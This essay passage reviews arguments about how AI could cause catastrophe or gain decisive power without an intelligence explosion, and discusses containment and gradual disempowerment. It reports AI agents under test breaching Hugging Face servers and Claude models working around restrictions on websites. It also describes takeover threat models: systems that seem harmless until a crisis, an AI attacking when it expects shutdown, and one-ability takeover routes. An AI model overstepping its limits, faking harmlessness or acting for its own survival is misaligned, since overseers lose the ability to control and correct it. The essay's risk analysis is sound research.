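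In 2015, Krakovna advised developers to keep near-general AI systems offline from the start. Anthropic moved closer to this advice almost eleven years later, in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, though not for other uses. Krakovna's advice has also become more expensive to follow, because much of the commercial value of current AI comes from what it can do online.

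The evidence on incentives is more mixed than her post might suggest. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* (2026). He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and wanted governments to be able to block risky training. Under his proposal, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that the essay also lists steps Anthropic has already taken on its own.

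So some of the people with the strongest incentives to race are asking for limits. But they are mostly asking governments to impose those limits, which suggests they don't expect competitors to slow down voluntarily. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the laws in the November essay are still proposals. The US government has its own reasons to race. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

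Since 2 August, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers may not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

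### The case for ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the strongest case that people can stay in control. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI could transform the world, but that this would take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. A better model has no large effect until companies build products with it and people change how they work. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly they could learn on real roads. Where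 mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, regulators and cautious users slow adoption further. If most of the risk comes from deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor believed, people have time to respond even when the methods improve very fast.

They also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that capable systems must therefore gain dangerous amounts of power, and they would rather limit that power than rely on giving the systems the right goals. Operators can do this with mostly familiar tools, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. For catastrophic risks, they recommend making society resilient enough to withstand failures rather than relying on every failure being prevented.

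Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than Krakovna about races between companies. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers all once competed at the expense of safety, and regulation ended those races by making companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. This is a good answer to Krakovna's point about commercial incentives, but it doesn't address her point about governments, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and no regulator has authority over rival states.

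The models that entered Hugging Face were still being tested, and one was a model OpenAI never meant to release. Slow adoption offers no protection at that stage. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

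They still see the incidents as mainly a security failure. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. Many AI safety researchers instead see the incidents as a failure of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, denies both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

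If known methods would have prevented the breach, the problem was solvable, but one of the world's richest AI companies did not use those methods. The incident supports Krakovna's prediction that researchers would skip containment measures, whether or not inconvenience was the reason.

The outcome was much milder than the one Krakovna feared. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI attributes this to attempts to complete its tests. They did not spread across thousands of machines that nobody could shut down. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this fits their expectation of continuity, because the dangerous behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public still reacted fiercely.

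That is evidence that people get warnings, but weaker evidence that later failures will be as easy to catch. People catch the agents that are bad at covering their tracks, so the first known incidents would probably look like this whichever side is right.

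## How AI could gain decisive power without an explosion

Misaligned objectives and weak containment make accidents likely, but to cause an existential catastrophe, AI would also have to prevail over people who could notice what was happening and resist. Krakovna didn't explain in 2015 how it would do so. She came closest when she remarked that humans routinely destroy animal habitats for resources, but using that as an explanation would assume that AI will have the kind of power over people that people have over animals.

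In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks separately whether people would lose theirs as a result. He uses "power" to mean things like money and technology that help with many goals. People might keep their power, since many companies and states are powerful in this sense without ruling everyone else.

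Decisive power here means what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the whole world. Its holder might never use that ability. How capable an AI must be to gain this advantage depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

### Which abilities would be enough

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (2016) was an early attempt to explain how AI could gain decisive power without an intelligence explosion. Sotala argues that a hard takeoff would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage, but isn't necessary. He suspects that earlier writers concentrated on hard takeoffs because they didn't have to ask which abilities mattered, since an AI vastly better than people at everything would have the advantage automatically. Without that assumption, one has to ask which abilities an AI needs and how good it must be at each compared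 with humans.

He answers that one offensive ability might be enough if it beats humanity's defences against it. In his main example, an AI is far ahead in a single destructive technology but only moderately good at logistics and production. It uses the technology to cripple society, and its logistics and production skills to build its own infrastructure.

Sotala thinks attack may be easier than defence, and cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Suppose defenders stop each attack with 99% probability, and the attacks are independent. The chance that they stop all of 100 attacks is:

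0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So at least one attack gets through about 63% of the time. But Schneier noted that society mostly still wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the social system. Sotala's scenario therefore requires an attack that is both hard to stop and far more destructive than the ones societies usually survive. If such an attack exists, a small edge in the right ability could be enough to gain decisive power, and an AI whose self-improvement levelled off slightly above human ability could still be dangerous.

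An AI's goals also affect how capable it has to be to take over. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi could accept any amount of destruction. One that wanted the people now alive to be happy would have to take over without killing many of them, which probably takes more skill.

In Sotala's account, the main restraint on an AI destroying civilisation is that it would have to survive afterwards. It gains nothing by attacking if it runs on electricity from human-run power stations and can't run its own. He allows one exception, for an AI that expects people to destroy it soon. Such an AI might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild, because waiting looks worse. Threatening it could therefore provoke the attack that the threat was meant to prevent.

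This dependence is probably the largest obstacle to a takeover by force at present, since power stations and chip factories still need people, but that may change. One commenter on Sotala's post noted that infrastructure will become increasingly automated, which makes it easier for an AI to survive alone and also gives it more to attack. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the hope that very unequal partners can go on needing each other, as cells need the mitochondria that supply most of their energy. Its counterexample is *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

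Krakovna later moved towards Sotala's framing of the question. In 2023 she advised people who discuss catastrophic risks to talk about capabilities instead of intelligence. She wrote that people tend to associate intelligence with skill in mathematics, when skill in politics may matter more for overpowering humans. She also stated the step missing from her 2015 post, that generally capable AI systems would be likely to outcompete or overpower people. Her evidence was that general capabilities such as language and technology have enabled humans to drive other species to extinction.

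That precedent is weaker than it looks, because no other species built humans, monitored them or had a chance to switch them off. But her view helps Sotala's case in one respect. She expects capabilities such as planning, research and deception to improve together. If they do, an AI that was ahead in some dangerous skill would probably also have many of the supporting skills it needed.

### Whether AI would build better AI first

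Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, starts from Krakovna's post and asks whether an intelligence explosion or a decisive advantage would come first. An explosion starts when AI becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, and AI gains a decisive advantage when it becomes sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its liking. If AI is relatively good at building AI, the explosion comes first and the advantage follows soon after. If it is relatively good at gaining power, it could reach a decisive advantage without an explosion.

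Mennen argues only that the second order is plausible. Cognitive tasks vary a lot in how hard they are for machines compared with humans, and in 2017 AI could not program AI well. He thought it would not be surprising if programming AI turned out to be one of the hardest tasks to automate. Meanwhile, an AI only somewhat superhuman in a few fields might spot a vulnerability that no human would think of, or design machines that outcompete people, provided it could get the resources to build them.

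His premise about programming now looks wrong. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain is unclear.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative. In one of them, a model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Another test covers research judgement. Given the record of a session up to the point where a researcher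 took a wrong turn, Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time. (Since the researcher had gone wrong in every case, this doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers overall.)

By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance that an AI fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was more cautious, stating that AI could not yet design and develop its successor by itself and might never do so.

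People still direct most of the work and the returns might diminish, so none of this is an intelligence explosion. But AI has turned out to be relatively good at building AI, which makes Mennen's order of events less likely than it seemed in 2017, though it doesn't affect Krakovna's conditional claim.

Mennen's other reason has held up better. An AI that could build a more capable successor might decline because, like its makers, it could not be sure that what it built would share its preferences. He thought this unlikely for an AI with an explicit description of its preferences, but today's models, like humans, don't have one. So far this has not slowed AI development, because models work on their successors at the request of the companies that train them. It would matter only once an AI could decide for itself whether to build a successor.

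Mennen also concedes to the sceptics that without an explosion, an AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, so its bid for power would be more likely to fail and containment would be more useful. The danger would be easier to foresee, and alignment would be easier too, partly because people could monitor and correct the system, and partly because a less powerful optimiser is worse at exploiting the gap between the goal it was given and the goal its designers meant. These are real advantages, but the failures to contain AI in 2026 suggest that developers won't always use them.

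After a reader commented, he added that a slower rise would probably leave many AIs with an advantage over humans but not over each other. None of them would then have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, because the others could stop it from dominating the world. The reader thought that people working with AI might also keep up with AI working alone for a significant time. Another commenter concluded from this that an AI would have to be considerably superhuman to beat people with AI helping them, and that reaching that level without an explosion would take a lot of time and resources.

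### A lead for one project

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even if many AI projects advance together, one could pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world.

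He began with military history. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a player with a lead of 400 points wins with a probability of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about that lead over the world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are fairly common between technology projects.

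He argued that a project could keep its lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. It would use all the public discoveries and keep its own secret, while each rival would have only the public ones and its own smaller set of secrets. Leaks might not close the gap in time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

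Kokotajlo later realized that in this argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the field produces 100 ideas a year, a project with a three-year lead has 300 secret ideas. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the others can produce 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project then needs 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace. The faster pace doesn't make the necessary lead easier to get, because the project still has to accumulate ten times as many secret ideas, which is hard if most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone shares.

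The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute its conclusion. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that a company, or an AI that had taken one over, would not need to fight the US government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could.

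### Losing control without a takeover

Sotala, Mennen and Kokotajlo all look for a way that AI could win a contest with humanity. Christiano thought the most likely catastrophe might not begin as a contest. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways humanity could lose control, which he calls going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

The whimper scenario comes from AI's growing power to achieve whatever is easy to measure. Police forces want to prevent crime, but reported crime is easier to measure, and suppressing complaints can reduce it. Investors want real control over their money, but a system can make them richer on paper while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have an effect on the world. For a while people notice such failures and patch the measures. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human judgement, so people hand that over to AI too,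 with another measurable target. A country that refused to go along would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano's "bang" scenario requires AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and these systems can gain influence by performing well while people are watching. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless then rewards seeming harmless. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, and he thought it might instead instil the intended goals before a system was sophisticated enough to fake them. If training did produce many influence-seeking systems, they might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack left society unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. At that point, they would gain more by seizing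 control than by cooperating, and no single system would need a decisive advantage over the world.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues go further and argue that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and workers become customers by earning wages. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can withhold their cooperation. Harmful ideologies tend to die out along with the communities that hold them. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, all of these pressures weaken at once. States that live on oil revenue are a partial example, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

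Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their income but depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. In an absolute loss, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

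*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this explains how most people could lose power but not how everyone could. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earned their own money, governments could tax it. If alignment had worked, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers, and they would have strong reason to avoid competing in ways that would end their own power. Extreme concentration of power in human hands would be more likely. The essay's rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

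This is a strong objection to the claim that alignment wouldn't help, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the few dozen. The objection is also weaker if alignment only partly succeeds. The same essay describes a world in which AIs don't seek power but aren't fully truthful either, and people come to prefer the ones that play down what is being lost. The essay finds the argument more convincing in that world than expected.

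Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different criticism that in these scenarios every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But he doesn't conclude that it would be safe, because he thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

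### What Krakovna's premises support

Krakovna's premises support the claim that general AI could do serious harm without an intelligence explosion well. A system with a flawed objective, broad access and careless operators can do a lot of damage even if it could not defeat humanity, and the breaches of 2026 were mild examples of this. But serious harm can fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

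A takeover without an intelligence explosion is consistent with Krakovna's premises but doesn't follow from them. Convergent instrumental goals could give an AI a motive to take over, and an AI that surpasses human ability might have the means. Someone would still have to show that it could overcome human defences, including those built with other AIs, and that it could manage without human infrastructure. Sotala identifies most of these conditions but doesn't show that any AI will meet them.

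A gradual loss of influence depends mainly on the first danger on Krakovna's list, human incentives, and doesn't require a drive for self-preservation or a failure of containment. She wrote about incentives to build powerful AI, but this scenario also requires incentives to hand decisions over to it, which Kulveit and colleagues added. The result might not be an existential catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains Bales's distinction between domination, where AI systems exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised and still live well, and 80,000 Hours accepts in *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions could look like a utopia. It would be a catastrophe if people lost their influence permanently and without choosing to, and the future then went badly by their own standards.
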